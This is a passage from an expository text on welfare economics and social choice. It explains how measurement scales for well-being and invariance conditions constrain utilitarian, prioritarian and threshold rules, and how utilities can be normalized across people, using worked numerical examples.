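If we can compare gains and losses between people but not levels, each person's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to Ana's utilities alone raises all three totals by 10, so the utilitarian ranking stays the same. Maximin fails this time, because the lowest utilities become 9, 6 and 5 and its choice moves from C to A.

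This scale does not permit multiplying Ana's utilities by 10. Doing so would change the totals to 30, 55 and 61 and move the utilitarian choice from A to C. A utilitarian therefore needs a common unit but not a common zero.

On this scale, anonymity and weak Pareto are enough to single out the utilitarian sum. d'Aspremont and Gevers present a proof that goes back to the mathematician John Milnor in 1954. We can follow it by comparing option A, (1, 9, 11), with (7, 7, 7), which has the same total.

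1. Each person has one utility in each list. Subtract the smaller of the two from both, which is a permitted change of that person's zero. The lists become (0, 2, 4) and (6, 0, 0).
2. Put each list in increasing order, which anonymity allows. This gives (0, 2, 4) and (0, 0, 6).
3. Subtract the smaller numbers again, which gives (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2).
4. Reorder again. Both lists are now (0, 0, 2).

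A list is exactly as good as itself, so A is exactly as good as a list in which everyone has 7. By the same argument, B is exactly as good as a list in which everyone has 6⅓. Weak Pareto then ranks A above B.

This derivation of utilitarianism relies not only on impartiality but also on the subtraction step, which removes information about how utility is distributed. We may subtract different amounts from different people only if we have no idea who is worse off than whom. Anyone who can see that Ana is far worse off than Ben in option A has a reason to reject that step. If we keep the step but drop anonymity, weighted sums that give different named people different weights also meet the remaining conditions.

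Roberts shows that it isn't enough to know which of two gains or losses is larger. Suppose Ana would lose more than Ben would gain, and Ben would gain more than Chloe would. If Ana loses 4, Ben gains 3 and Chloe gains 2, total utility rises by 1. If Ana loses 6 instead, it falls by 1, even though the order of the three changes is the same. Roberts proves that if a rule may use only the order of gains and losses between the two options it is ranking, versions of Arrow's conditions force it to give equal weight to two people and none to anyone else, which in a society of millions is hardly better than a dictatorship.

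Other options can solve this problem. If a third option would give Ben a further gain exactly as large as Chloe's, we can add that gain to Ben's and compare the total with Ana's loss. With enough such options, the order of gains and losses determines their relative sizes, which we need to compare sums of utility. The utilities we assign to any two options then reflect information from the others. The usual independence condition allows this because it applies only after we have assigned the utilities.

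### Levels and units together

Under cardinal full comparability, we can compare both levels and gains, and we may rewrite utilities only by multiplying everyone's by the same positive number and adding the same constant. Roberts remarks that economists tend to regard this as rich information, but cardinal full comparability still excludes most of the rules that prioritarians like.

In 1978 Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved that, with three or more people, any rule on this scale that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity and separability must either be leximin or rank outcomes by total utility whenever the totals differ. Eric Maskin showed the same year that if continuity replaces minimal equity, only the utilitarian sum remains.

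This is a serious problem for prioritarians. Their rules satisfy all of Maskin's other axioms, so none of them can pass the test on this scale. The example shows two prioritarian rules failing:

| Rule and rewriting | A | B | C | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare, original utilities | 99 | 216 | 150 | B |
| Nash welfare, 10 added to every utility | 4,389 | 4,256 | 3,600 | A |
| Kolm–Pollak, γ = 0.1, original utilities | −1.644 | −1.626 | −1.762 | B |
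| Kolm–Pollak, γ = 0.1, every utility divided by 10 | −2.800 | −2.816 | −2.844 | A |

Roberts illustrates the restriction with an example. Suppose we judge that, in a society of two, (10, 10) is exactly as good as (8, 14). Halving every utility and then adding 5 leaves (10, 10) unchanged but turns (8, 14) into (9, 12). Doubling every utility and then subtracting 10 also leaves (10, 10) unchanged but turns (8, 14) into (6, 18). All three unequal lists must therefore be exactly as good as (10, 10). This means we must accept the same rate of exchange for large departures from equality as for small ones. We also can't care more about inequality among the destitute than among the rich, since adding a constant to everyone's utility changes no comparison of levels or gains.

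Rank-weighted rules satisfy these restrictions. Giving the worse-off person twice the weight of the better-off one reproduces Roberts's judgments, because 2 × 10 + 10, 2 × 8 + 14, 2 × 9 + 12 and 2 × 6 + 18 all equal 30. Maskin's theorem does not apply to these rules because they violate separability. d'Aspremont and Gevers report that only rank-weighted rules satisfy the other axioms, a form of Pigou–Dalton that allows ties, and separability restricted to lists that put people in the same order from worst off to best off. Someone who can compare only levels and gains, and who wants a continuous, inequality-averse rule, therefore has to let bystanders affect the ranking.

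### A fixed unit or a fixed zero

Prioritarians who want to keep separability need utilities that contain more information. They could use a common translation scale, on which the unit is fixed and only the common zero is arbitrary. A gain of 3 is then a definite amount of well-being rather than just three times some other gain. Blackorby and Bossert report that, on this scale, the axioms of Maskin's theorem lead to the Kolm–Pollak family or the utilitarian sum. Adding b to everyone's utility leaves a Kolm–Pollak ranking unchanged because it multiplies every term e^(−γu) by the same factor, e^(−γb). But dividing every utility by 10 has the same effect as lowering γ from 0.1 to 0.01, which is why it changes the choice in the example from B to A.

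The other possibility is a common ratio scale, on which zero is fixed and only the common unit is arbitrary. The same axioms then allow only the global means of order r. Such a rule scores each utility u as u^r if it is zero or more and as −β(−u)^r if it is negative, then adds up the scores. Both r and β must be positive. Multiplying every utility by a positive number a multiplies every score by a^r, so the ranking stays the same. d'Aspremont and Gevers credit Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson with the work behind such results for both scales.

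For positive utilities, a global mean with r below 1 is the isoelastic rule with γ = 1 − r. For negative utilities, however, it favors the better off. Suppose that r = 0.5, β = 1, and two people have utilities of −1 and −9. Their scores are −1 and −3, which add up to −4. If both had −5 instead, the total score would be about −4.47, so the rule prefers the unequal outcome. With r above 1, the rule favors the better off when utilities are positive. Only r = 1 avoids both problems, and the rule is then the utilitarian sum, possibly with a different weight for negative utilities.

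These difficulties disappear if all utilities are positive. So does the restriction to positive r, which was needed only because logarithms and negative powers are undefined at zero. The whole isoelastic family then passes, including Nash welfare and values of γ above 1.

The axioms alone do not guarantee aversion to inequality on either scale. They also allow the sum of e^(γu) on a translation scale and, when utilities are positive, the sum of squares on a ratio scale. Both rules favor the better off, and the Pigou–Dalton principle excludes them.

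### Why Nash welfare needs a zero but no common unit

Unlike other isoelastic rules, Nash welfare doesn't require us to know how one person's units of utility compare with another's. If we multiply Ana's utilities by 10 and leave Ben's and Chloe's alone, the products become 990, 2,160 and 1,500. Each is ten times as large as before, so the ranking stays the same. Under the isoelastic rule with γ = 0.5, the same change turns the ranking from B, A, C into B, C, A.

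With the product, we compare proportional changes. From B to C, Ana's utility rises by a quarter, Ben's falls by a sixth and Chloe's falls by a third. Multiplying 5/4, 5/6 and 2/3 gives about 0.69, which is less than 1, so C is worse than B. These fractions don't depend on the unit of utility, so we can use a different unit for each person.

d'Aspremont and Gevers show that, with separate ratio scales and positive utilities, Nash welfare is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity. Their proof takes logarithms. Multiplying Ana's utilities by 10 adds a constant to their logarithms, which is just a change of Ana's zero on the logarithmic scale. The theorem that singles out the utilitarian sum therefore applies to the logarithms, and adding those gives the Nash welfare ranking.

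The zeros, however, must stay fixed. Adding 10 to Ana's utilities alone changes the products to 1,089, 756 and 450, and the choice moves from B to A. As d'Aspremont and Gevers stress, separate ratio scales therefore keep something comparable between people. For example, zero might represent each person's worst option, which can differ from person to person.

The rule takes its name from John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory, in which zero represents the status quo, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. The rule subtracts each person's status quo utility before multiplying. Any constant added to a person's utilities then cancels out, so the rule works even when utilities are cardinal but can't be compared between people. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the ranking of two options depends on a third, the status quo.

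A shared zero also has some use without ratios. List (2001), in *A note on introducing a "zeroline" of welfare as an escape route*, considers utilities that record only each person's own ranking and which outcomes put them above or below zero. This is enough to escape Arrow's theorem, but only in a limited way. For example, we could rank outcomes by the number of people above zero and let one named person break ties. Arrow's conditions allow this because the named person doesn't always get their way, but it is far from impartial.

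Nash welfare also depends on everyone's utility being positive. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, prove that if each person's utility is measured on a separate ratio scale and can be positive or negative, the only continuous rules that satisfy weak Pareto are dictatorships. Nebel gives a simpler proof.

If the first person's utility is positive and the second's is negative in two lists, separate rescaling can turn one list into the other. All such lists must therefore compare with (0, 0) in the same way. They can't all be exactly as good as (0, 0), because some of them are better than others for both people. So they are either all better than (0, 0) or all worse, and the same holds for lists with the signs reversed.

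An impartial rule has to treat these two groups alike. Suppose it ranks both below (0, 0). By weak Pareto, (0, −1) is then worse than (0, 0), and by continuity it is worse than some list close to (0, 0), say (−d, 0) with a small positive d. For the same reasons, (−d, 0) is worse than (0, −e) for some small positive e. But if we multiply the second person's utilities by e, the first ranking becomes (0, −e) is worse than (−d, 0), which contradicts the second. A similar argument shows that the rule can't rank both groups above (0, 0). So one group is better than (0, 0) and the other is worse, and the sign of one person's utility decides which.

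If all utilities are negative, as when they represent costs, −log(−u) can replace the logarithm, as Hammond (1996) points out in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*. Ranking outcomes by the sum of these terms means preferring the smallest product of costs, which is unattractive because it can favor unequal burdens. For example, the rule prefers costs of 1 and 9, whose product is 9, to costs of 5 and 5, whose product is 25.

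To use Nash welfare, we need a zero for each person that lies below every utility they could have in the options under consideration. Lowering the zeros until this is true can change which option the rule chooses, because lowering everyone's zero by 10 is the same as adding 10 to every utility, the change that moved the choice from B to A.

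## Handling rules that seem to need an absolute scale

A sufficientarian rule with its threshold fixed at 5 fails the invariance test on every scale discussed so far. It would pass on an absolute scale, where neither the zero nor the unit is arbitrary, so each person's well-being has exactly one correct number. Counting uses an absolute scale. If a book has 334 pages, no other number describes its length in pages equally well. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, mention voter turnout, understood as the percentage of eligible voters who vote, as another possible example.

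On an absolute scale, the only permitted transformation of the utilities leaves them unchanged. Every rule, whatever its formula, therefore satisfies the requirement that permitted transformations not alter its ranking.

Hardly anyone believes that well-being has an absolute scale. It could be correct to call Ana's well-being 4 and a mistake to call it 40 only if well-being had a natural unit, and nobody has found one. Mass doesn't have one either, since a kilogram is no more correct than a pound. Most authors therefore accept at most a common ratio scale for well-being. The matching invariance condition, which Nebel calls multiplicative invariance, is that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number must never change a ranking. Several serious ethical views violate this condition.

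### Views that give some levels special importance

Suppose a rule gives priority to the worse off only below a utility of 50, and adds utilities up above that level. In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel uses such a rule to compare (45, 45) with (60, 30). The totals are equal, but the person at 30 is far below the threshold, so the rule ranks (45, 45) higher. Doubling every utility gives (90, 90) and (120, 60). Everyone is now above 50, so only the total matters and the two outcomes tie. For example, if each unit below 50 counts twice, the scores are 180 and 170 with the original utilities, and 280 each with the doubled ones.

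Critical levels raise the same problem when a decision affects how many people will exist. If we rank populations of different sizes by total utility, a large enough number of lives barely worth living ranks above any given number of excellent lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Critical-level utilitarians try to avoid it by subtracting a fixed positive amount c from each person's utility before adding, so an extra life makes things better only if its utility is above c.

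With c = 5, one person at 10 scores 5, and adding a second person at 1 lowers the score to 1. If everyone is ten times better off, one person at 100 scores 95, and adding a second person at 10 raises the score to 100. So adding the second person changes from bad to good when both utilities are multiplied by ten.

Some egalitarians also violate multiplicative invariance. Nebel cites Kolm's account of the agreement that ended the French strikes of May 1968 by raising everyone's pay by the same percentage. Laborers on 80 pounds a month received 10 more and executives on 800 received 100 more. Radicals felt cheated because the gap had grown from 720 pounds to 810. Someone who thinks about well-being this way might judge (0, 4) and (1, 1) equally good but rank (25, 25) above (0, 100). Multiplicative invariance rules this out, because multiplying both distributions by 25 must not change how they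 compare.

All these views may be wrong, but if they are, there should be some ethical objection to them. It would be odd if we could dismiss them just because well-being has no natural unit.

### Priority to the worse off below zero

Prioritarians can do without an absolute scale when all utilities are positive, because isoelastic rules then satisfy multiplicative invariance. This is why Adler prefers them to other prioritarian rules. But some utilities may be negative, since zero usually stands for a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living, and a life of unrelieved suffering would fall below it.

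The isoelastic formula's treatment of a life with negative utility depends on γ. At γ = 0.5, the formula requires the square root of a negative number, so a single such life leaves the whole sum undefined and the rule can't rank anything. At γ = 3, the formula is −1/(2u²), which gives −0.5 for a utility of −1 and about −0.13 for a utility of −2, so making miserable people more miserable raises the total. At γ = 2/3, transfers from worse-off to better-off people raise the total when both have negative utility.

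We could restrict the rule to cases where everyone's life is worth living, but we are never certain of that. Someone who ranks policies by their expected score needs a score for every possible outcome, however unlikely.

Another response is to put zero at the worst possible life. There probably isn't one, since for any terrible life we can imagine another with more suffering. Even if there is, the rule fails badly when populations differ in size. At γ = 2 a life scores −1/u, so one life at 0.01, barely above the worst possible, scores −100. A population of 10,001 wonderful lives at 100 scores −100.01, so the rule ranks the one horrible life higher. With γ below 1 every life has a positive score, so enough lives barely better than the worst possible outrank any number of excellent ones. The logarithmic rule, γ = 1, avoids both results, but its ranking of populations depends on the unit. Three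 people at 1 are as good as two people at 1, because log 1 is zero. If the unit is halved, the same lives are at 2, and three people are better than two.

One could also move the zero for each decision to the lowest utility anyone has in any available option, but then an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Nebel shows this with two equally miserable people, when we can either give each of them 1 unit or give 3 units to one of them. Relative to the lowest available level, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3). At γ = 0.5 the rule compares sums of square roots, which are 2 and about 1.73, so it favors helping both. If a third option would make both people 100 units worse off, it sets a new zero, and the original options become (101, 101) and (100, 103). The sums are then about 20.10 and 20.15, so the rule favors helping only one. Anyone who could add a terrible option could therefore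 manipulate the decision.

Nebel proves that no continuous prioritarian rule satisfies multiplicative invariance if utilities can be both positive and negative. The proof uses a case with four people.

1. Start from (0, 0, 0, 0) and let the first person gain 1. If nobody loses anything, the result is better by strong Pareto. If the second person loses 1, the result is worse by Pigou–Dalton. By continuity, some loss between 0 and 1 makes the result exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). Suppose it is ½, although the proof works for any other figure. Then (1, −½, 0, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).
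2. Double every utility. By multiplicative invariance, (2, −1, 0, 0) is also exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).
3. Transfer 1 from the first person to the third, which gives (1, −1, 1, 0). Then transfer ½ from the fourth person to the second, which gives (1, −½, 1, −½). By Pigou–Dalton, both transfers are improvements, so (1, −½, 1, −½) is better than (0, 0, 0, 0).
4. By separability and step 1, replacing 0 and 0 with 1 and −½ for the first two people makes the outcome neither better nor worse, whatever the other two have. By anonymity, the same holds for the last two people. So (1, −½, 1, −½) is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0), which contradicts step 3.

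A prioritarian accepts every condition in the proof except multiplicative invariance, and must therefore reject step 2. Kolm–Pollak rules satisfy all the remaining conditions, so those conditions are consistent. With γ at about 0.96, such a rule ranks (1, −½, 0, 0) level with (0, 0, 0, 0), but it ranks (2, −1, 0, 0) lower. These rules can handle negative utilities, and Adler rejects them only because they violate multiplicative invariance. If violating it did require a natural unit of well-being, prioritarians would have a serious problem.

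### Better lives or smaller units

Sen noticed in 1977 that invariance conditions don't distinguish a change in people's welfare from a change in the unit used to measure it. If everyone's utility number doubles, people may have become twice as well off, or we may have halved the unit. A ranking shouldn't depend on the choice of unit, but there may be good reason for it to change when people's lives improve. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, a condition on the numbers alone has to cover both. Sen did not propose a remedy.

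Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, construct an example in which the difference matters. Their rule sets a minimum acceptable level of utility. It ranks two outcomes by total utility if everyone reaches the minimum in both, and otherwise by the utility of the worst-off person. For example, utility could be life expectancy and the minimum could be 25 years.

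| Situation | Outcome x | Outcome y | Minimum | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lives, in years | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 25 | x, on the total |
| Lives half as long, in years | (20, 35) | (25, 25) | 25 | y, on the lowest |
| Lives half as long, in half-years | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 50 | y, on the lowest |

The top and bottom rows describe different lives, so it is reasonable to rank them differently. The standard framework's independence condition doesn't allow this because the two rows contain the same utilities.

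Hedden and Nebel, who extend the argument to concepts with several dimensions, such as democracy, point out that the theorems deriving a short list of admissible rules from a type of scale rely on two incompatible readings of the numbers. The theorems use both independence and invariance. Independence is plausible only if the same number always stands for the same amount of well-being, while invariance is plausible only if the same number can stand for different amounts, because the scale may have changed. This is a powerful objection, and it applies to the arguments for leximin and the utilitarian sum as much as to the case against thresholds.

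Morreau and Weymark respond by attaching to every list of utilities a scale that specifies what the numbers mean. The Pareto and independence conditions then apply only to lists on the same scale, and the invariance condition applies only when the same lives are measured on different scales. We may choose any ranking for one scale that meets the other conditions, and the invariance condition determines the ranking for every other scale.

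*Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality* (Sakamoto, 2021) explains the idea with currencies. At 100 yen to the dollar, incomes of ($1, $5, $10) and ($2, $3, $5) should rank the same way as (¥100, ¥500, ¥1,000) and (¥200, ¥300, ¥500), because they are the same incomes. But ($100, $500, $1,000) and ($200, $300, $500) need not rank that way, because these people are a hundred times richer. A rule that applies a concave function g to incomes in dollars should therefore apply g to 0.01 times each income in yen.

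Nebel objects that this gives us a different rule for each scale instead of one rule that works on all of them. *Utils and Shmutils* proposes applying the rule to quantities of well-being rather than to numbers. For example, 1 kilogram and 1,000 grams are the same quantity, even though 1 and 1,000 are different numbers. Likewise, if 1 util equals 10 shmutils, then (1 util, 4 utils) and (10 shmutils, 40 shmutils) are the same distribution, so every rule must rank them equally. The distribution (10 utils, 40 utils) is different, because both people are ten times better off in it.

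The parameters of a rule then need units too. A threshold has to be 50 utils, for example, because we can't compare a quantity of well-being with the bare number 50. In a Kolm–Pollak rule, the exponent in e^(−γu) must be a bare number, because we can't raise e to the power of 3 utils. So γ must be measured in units of 1/util, which makes the units in γu cancel.

Growth over time works the same way. Suppose trees start 1 meter tall and double in height every year. A tree that grows for one year and another that grows for two average 3 meters, while two that each grow for a year and nine months average about 3.4. If all these periods were twelve times as long, the first pair would be taller on average, but nobody concludes from this that the year must be the natural unit of time. Measuring the original periods in months also makes every number twelve times as large. The heights don't change,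 as long as we write the law as doubling every 12 months.

In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel goes further and ranks lists of well-being levels without assigning them numbers. This shows that a threshold doesn't require a unit of well-being. The Mohs scale only puts minerals in order of hardness, but a collector can still keep only rocks above a certain level. Similarly, a rule could favor the outcome with more people above some level of well-being and use leximin to break ties, even if we can only say which of two people is better off.

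A Kolm–Pollak rule requires ratios of well-being levels to be meaningful, so that it can compare each person's level with a fixed level, λ. This doesn't make λ a natural unit of well-being, because the same rule can be written with a different λ if the base e is changed to match, just as radioactive decay can be described by the time it takes half the atoms to decay or the time it takes nine tenths of them.

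Sakamoto acknowledges that reading the conditions as applying only within a fixed scale is mathematically equivalent to assuming that the numbers themselves are fully comparable, as they are on an absolute scale. The new approach gives a good reason why someone can use a threshold without believing in a natural unit, but it also means that the type of scale no longer narrows down the choice of rule.

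In an example from Nebel, we know only the order of each person's own levels of well-being. We could still choose one set of numbers for each person, declare these sets special and add the numbers up. Nebel calls this rule grotesque and compares it to ranking objects by their mass in grams plus their height in inches. But the framework allows even this rule, so the objection has to be that the rule makes every level of well-being special for no reason.

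### What can be said for invariance

Published criticism of this approach is hard to find. Nebel makes the best case for keeping the invariance conditions. Suppose everyone were twice as well off in every option. If we can tell how well off someone is only by comparing them with other people and other options, nobody could notice the doubling, because all the ratios would be the same. Yet under a rule with a threshold, it might change which option is best, so the correct ranking would depend on something we could never find out.

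Nebel is not much troubled by this. We could still know many rankings, for instance when one option is better for everyone. And sometimes we are confident about which outcome is better before we know people's levels of well-being, which could help us determine those levels.

A more ambitious argument is that if nobody could detect the doubling, the two situations are the same. Some philosophers say this about a universe in which everything has twice its actual mass. But we can work out which physical changes would be undetectable because we know the laws of physics, whereas the laws of ethics are what we are trying to establish. If doubling everyone's well-being changes which outcome is better, it makes a difference that we might detect through moral judgment. Assuming that it makes no such difference amounts to assuming the invariance condition.

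The remaining reason to prefer rules that satisfy the invariance conditions is simplicity, since they don't need special levels or constants. Nebel accepts this as a reason when other things are equal. It is stronger in practice than in theory, because someone has to decide where the special level lies. Nebel allows that its location could be a brute fact about which distributions are better than others, which may be coherent but doesn't help anyone who has to pick a threshold. *Utils and Shmutils* compares such constants with the gravitational constant, which also has a unit and which physicists accept because their best theory requires it. The comparison is limited, because physicists can measure the gravitational constant.

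We can define a threshold by describing a life instead of choosing a number. We can care whether water boils without caring that its boiling point at sea level is 100 on the Celsius scale. Similarly, we might set a threshold at a life with enough food, a safe home and no constant pain, then find its number on whatever scale we are using. Morreau and Weymark compare utilities to school grades, where a written standard describes the work that deserves an A. Describing a life this way locates the threshold, but we still need an argument that people below it deserve special priority.

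We can derive the γ of a Kolm–Pollak rule from judgments about lives, even though it doesn't correspond to any particular kind of life. Under the rule, a small gain counts e^(γd) times as much for one person as for another who is better off by d. Suppose we describe two lives and judge that a small gain would count twice as much for a person living the worse one. Then γ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the difference in well-being between the two lives. We can check this value against judgments about other pairs of lives. If those judgments lead to very different values of γ, no Kolm–Pollak rule fits what we believe, and we should look for another formula.

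### Converting parameters along with the scale

Anyone who sets a parameter that has a unit should record the scale it belongs to and convert the parameter whenever the scale changes.

| Parameter | After multiplying every utility by k | After adding b to every utility |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or critical level | Multiply it by k | Add b to it |
| Kolm–Pollak γ | Divide it by k | No change |
| Isoelastic γ | No change | No change, but subtract b from each utility before using the formula |
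| Rank weights | No change | No change |

In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, dividing every utility by 10 moved the Kolm–Pollak choice from B to A only because γ stayed at 0.1. If we also raise γ to 1, the exponents don't change and B stays first. Similarly, if we multiply the utilities by 10 and raise the sufficientarian threshold from 5 to 50, the rule still chooses C.

The isoelastic γ has no unit because the rule compares people by the ratio of their utilities. But the zero of the utility scale, like a threshold, represents a level of well-being, and it must represent the same level when we convert utilities to a new scale. In the case of the two miserable people, the extra option moved the zero to a much worse life. This changed the rule, and no conversion could have preserved the original choice.

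To convert a parameter, we need to know how the two scales are related. Suppose one survey asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 and another scores their health from 0 to 100. A threshold of 5 in the first survey may not correspond to 50 in the second, since a person with a health score of 50 may be much better or worse off than someone who rates their life at 5. Unless we can find people or lives that appear on both scales, we can't say where the threshold falls in the second survey, and we can only use rules that give the same ranking wherever it falls. The invariance test was designed to find these rules.

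## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

In the example with options A = (1, 9, 11), B = (4, 6, 9) and C = (5, 5, 6), we chose utilities for Ana, Ben and Chloe on a common scale. For real people, someone has to work out such utilities from choices, survey answers or ethical judgment, and many economists have argued that this can't be done.

### Whether anything could settle a comparison

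The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons doubted that different people's utilities could be compared. He argued that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, but if it were more sensitive "in a like ratio in all directions", nobody could ever discover the difference (quoted in Levy and Peart 2016).

In the example, Ana is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 75% chance of C and a 25% chance of A, because the lottery's expected utility is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4, the same as B's. If we multiply all her utilities by 1,000, she ranks the options in the same order and is still indifferent between B and this lottery. No choice she makes could show which numbers are right, but the utilitarian sum is highest for A with the original numbers and for C with the new ones.

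Robbins concluded that comparisons of different people's utilities belong to ethics, not economics. According to Murray Rothbard's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Robbins held that they could be made with a single ethical assumption, that people in similar circumstances have an equal capacity for satisfaction. Robbins thought any good democrat would assume this anyway, and in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted in 1997) he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". Arrow went further in 1950, assuming that utility is "not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics", so that a person's ranking of the options contains all the relevant information about their tastes.

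Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, replies to Arrow with a case about five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x to y and the fifth prefers y to x, so x looks better. Then we learn that the four get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has an illness that will be treated under y but kill her under x. No child's ranking has changed, but almost anyone would now choose y. Like Sen's example of Nero, though, the case is too extreme to help with closer comparisons.

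Adler and Decancq (2021) give a more systematic reply in *Well-Being Measurement*. Their Same History Principle holds that two people are equally well off if they have the same preferences and the same attributes, such as income, health, lifespan and happiness. This allows us to compare gains as well as levels. Suppose we accept that curing Stacey's asthma would do her more good than a longer holiday, and that Thom's life and preferences, with and without a longer holiday, would be exactly the same as Stacey's. Then the cure would do Stacey more good than the holiday would do Thom. Anyone who compares gains within one life therefore has no good reason to reject every comparison between lives.

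It seems reasonable to ignore the possibility that Thom still feels everything a thousand times as strongly, because nothing else about the two people would explain such a difference. A more serious limitation is that the principle covers only people with the same preferences. To compare Ana with Ben, who want opposite things, we need a further assumption, and each of the usual methods relies on a different one.

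| Method | Data | Assumption | What we can then compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-to-one normalization | Choices between lotteries | Everyone's best and worst options are equally far apart | Gains and losses |
| Variance normalization | Choices between lotteries | Everyone's utilities are equally spread out | Gains and losses |
| Extended preferences | Judgments about being a given person in a given situation | Everyone would make the same judgments | Levels, gains and losses |
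| Money metric or equivalent income | Choices between goods, or between income and things like health | Equal money in a reference situation means equal well-being | Levels, gains, losses and ratios |
| Corrected life satisfaction | Ratings, plus calibration questions | People use the rating scale in the same way for both | Levels, and also gains and losses if ratings rise evenly with well-being |

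### Giving everyone the same range

Normalization rescales each person's utilities by a fixed procedure so that we can add or compare them. The best-known procedure sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. Ana's utilities of 1, 4 and 5 become 0, 0.75 and 1. The 0.75 means that she finds B exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.75 probability of her best option and a 0.25 probability of her worst. Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of everyone's rescaled utilities.

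Multiplying Ana's original utilities by 1,000 no longer matters, because the rescaling undoes it. The rule is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) cites Arrow's own observation that this condition must be dropped if comparisons are to rest on people's preferences. The only evidence that someone strongly prefers x to y is how they rank x and y against other options. Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's axioms, mainly by letting the social ranking respond to how intense preferences are, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened set.

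However, the result can then depend on which other options are included. Suppose we add option D = (1, −91, −89), which is very bad for Ben and Chloe and no better than A for Ana.

| Option | Ana, Ben, Chloe without D | Total | Ana, Ben, Chloe with D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 0, 1, 1 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.75, 0.25, 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.75, 0.97, 0.98 | 2.70 |
| C | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1, 0.96, 0.95 | 2.91 |
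| D | | | 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 |

The choice moves from A to C, although nobody prefers D to A and nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed. Ben's range has grown from 4 to 100, so his loss from the move shrinks from 1 to 0.04, while Ana's gain still counts as 1. Arrow noticed in 1951 that adding or removing such inferior options can affect the ranking, according to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024).

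One response is to normalize utilities over every possible option instead of only the available ones. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) compares the two versions. If we use only the available options (the menu), the ranking doesn't depend on what people think of unavailable ones, but removing an option from the menu can reverse the ranking of the rest. If we use all possible options, changing the menu doesn't affect how the remaining options are ranked, but preferences about unavailable options can. For each version, Peitler and Schlag weaken a different one of Arrow's requirements and show that the version is the only rule that satisfies the resulting axioms, as long as there are enough possible options (at least ten for three people).

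The kindergarten case favors the wider set. If x and y are the only options, each child's utilities become 0 and 1, so relative utilitarianism is the same as majority voting and x wins by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag add four possible outcomes, in each of which a different one of the first four children dies and the rest get 1,001 toys. Losing one toy is then a tiny part of each child's utility range, and y wins with a total of nearly 5 to x's 4.

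But someone has to decide which outcomes are possible, and that decision can determine the result. If we add option E = (−95, 9, 11), a disaster for Ana alone, her range also grows to 100. The totals become 2.96 for A, 2.94 for B and 2.91 for C, so A is first again. Nobody would choose D or E, but adding D alone puts C first, while adding both puts A first. Unless there is a principled way to draw up the list, normalizing over all possible options is no more defensible than normalizing over the menu.

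Even when the list of options is agreed, giving everyone's utility the same range is an ethical assumption. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, express it as a rate of exchange between probabilities: moving one percentage point of probability from Ana's worst option to her best is worth as much as doing the same for Ben, whatever those options are. This is quite plausible if the options run from the worst life a person could have to the best, and Robbins's assumption that people have equal capacity for satisfaction would support it. With a short list, one person may be choosing between two desserts while another is choosing between life and death, so the assumption is often absurd.

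The philosopher Daniel Hausman used this unfairness in 1995 to argue that well-being can't consist in getting what one prefers. He held that the zero-to-one rule is the only way to compare different people's preferences, that the rule is unfair, and that no account of well-being is tenable if it leaves us with unfair comparisons. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ruth Weintraub rejects his arguments that the rule is the only way, and adds that the demand for fair comparisons would also count against other plausible accounts of well-being.

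Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, give axioms for another normalization, which scales utilities so that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line. Suppose one person's utility from an income y is √y, another's is log y, and the poverty line is 100. An extra dollar there adds 0.05 to the first person's utility and 0.01 to the second's, so we multiply the second person's utilities by 5. At an income of 400, an extra dollar then adds 0.025 for the first person and 0.0125 for the second. Adding a disaster to the available options can't change these numbers, but they depend on where we draw the poverty line.

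### Giving everyone the same spread

Variance normalization subtracts a person's average utility from each of their utilities and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the utilities typically lie from the average. Although this method uses every option instead of only the best and worst, adding D in the example again moves the choice from A to C. The totals for A, B and C are 1.14, 0.16 and −1.30 without D, and 0.28, 1.85 and 2.31 with it.

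Listing an option twice can also change its ranking of the options, a fault that zero-to-one normalization avoids. Suppose one person's utilities for four options are 10, 0, 5 and 0, and another's are 0, 10, 0 and 5. The first two options tie. If we list the third option twice, the first person's utilities become less spread out than the second person's, so the first person's gains count for more and the first option wins. If we list the fourth option twice instead, the second option wins.

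Survey researchers sometimes standardize each respondent's answers in the same way. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, object that this removes real differences in well-being along with differences in how people use the scale. Someone whose answers are all high may tend to choose high numbers or may have an excellent life, and standardizing treats both cases alike.

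### Imagining being someone else

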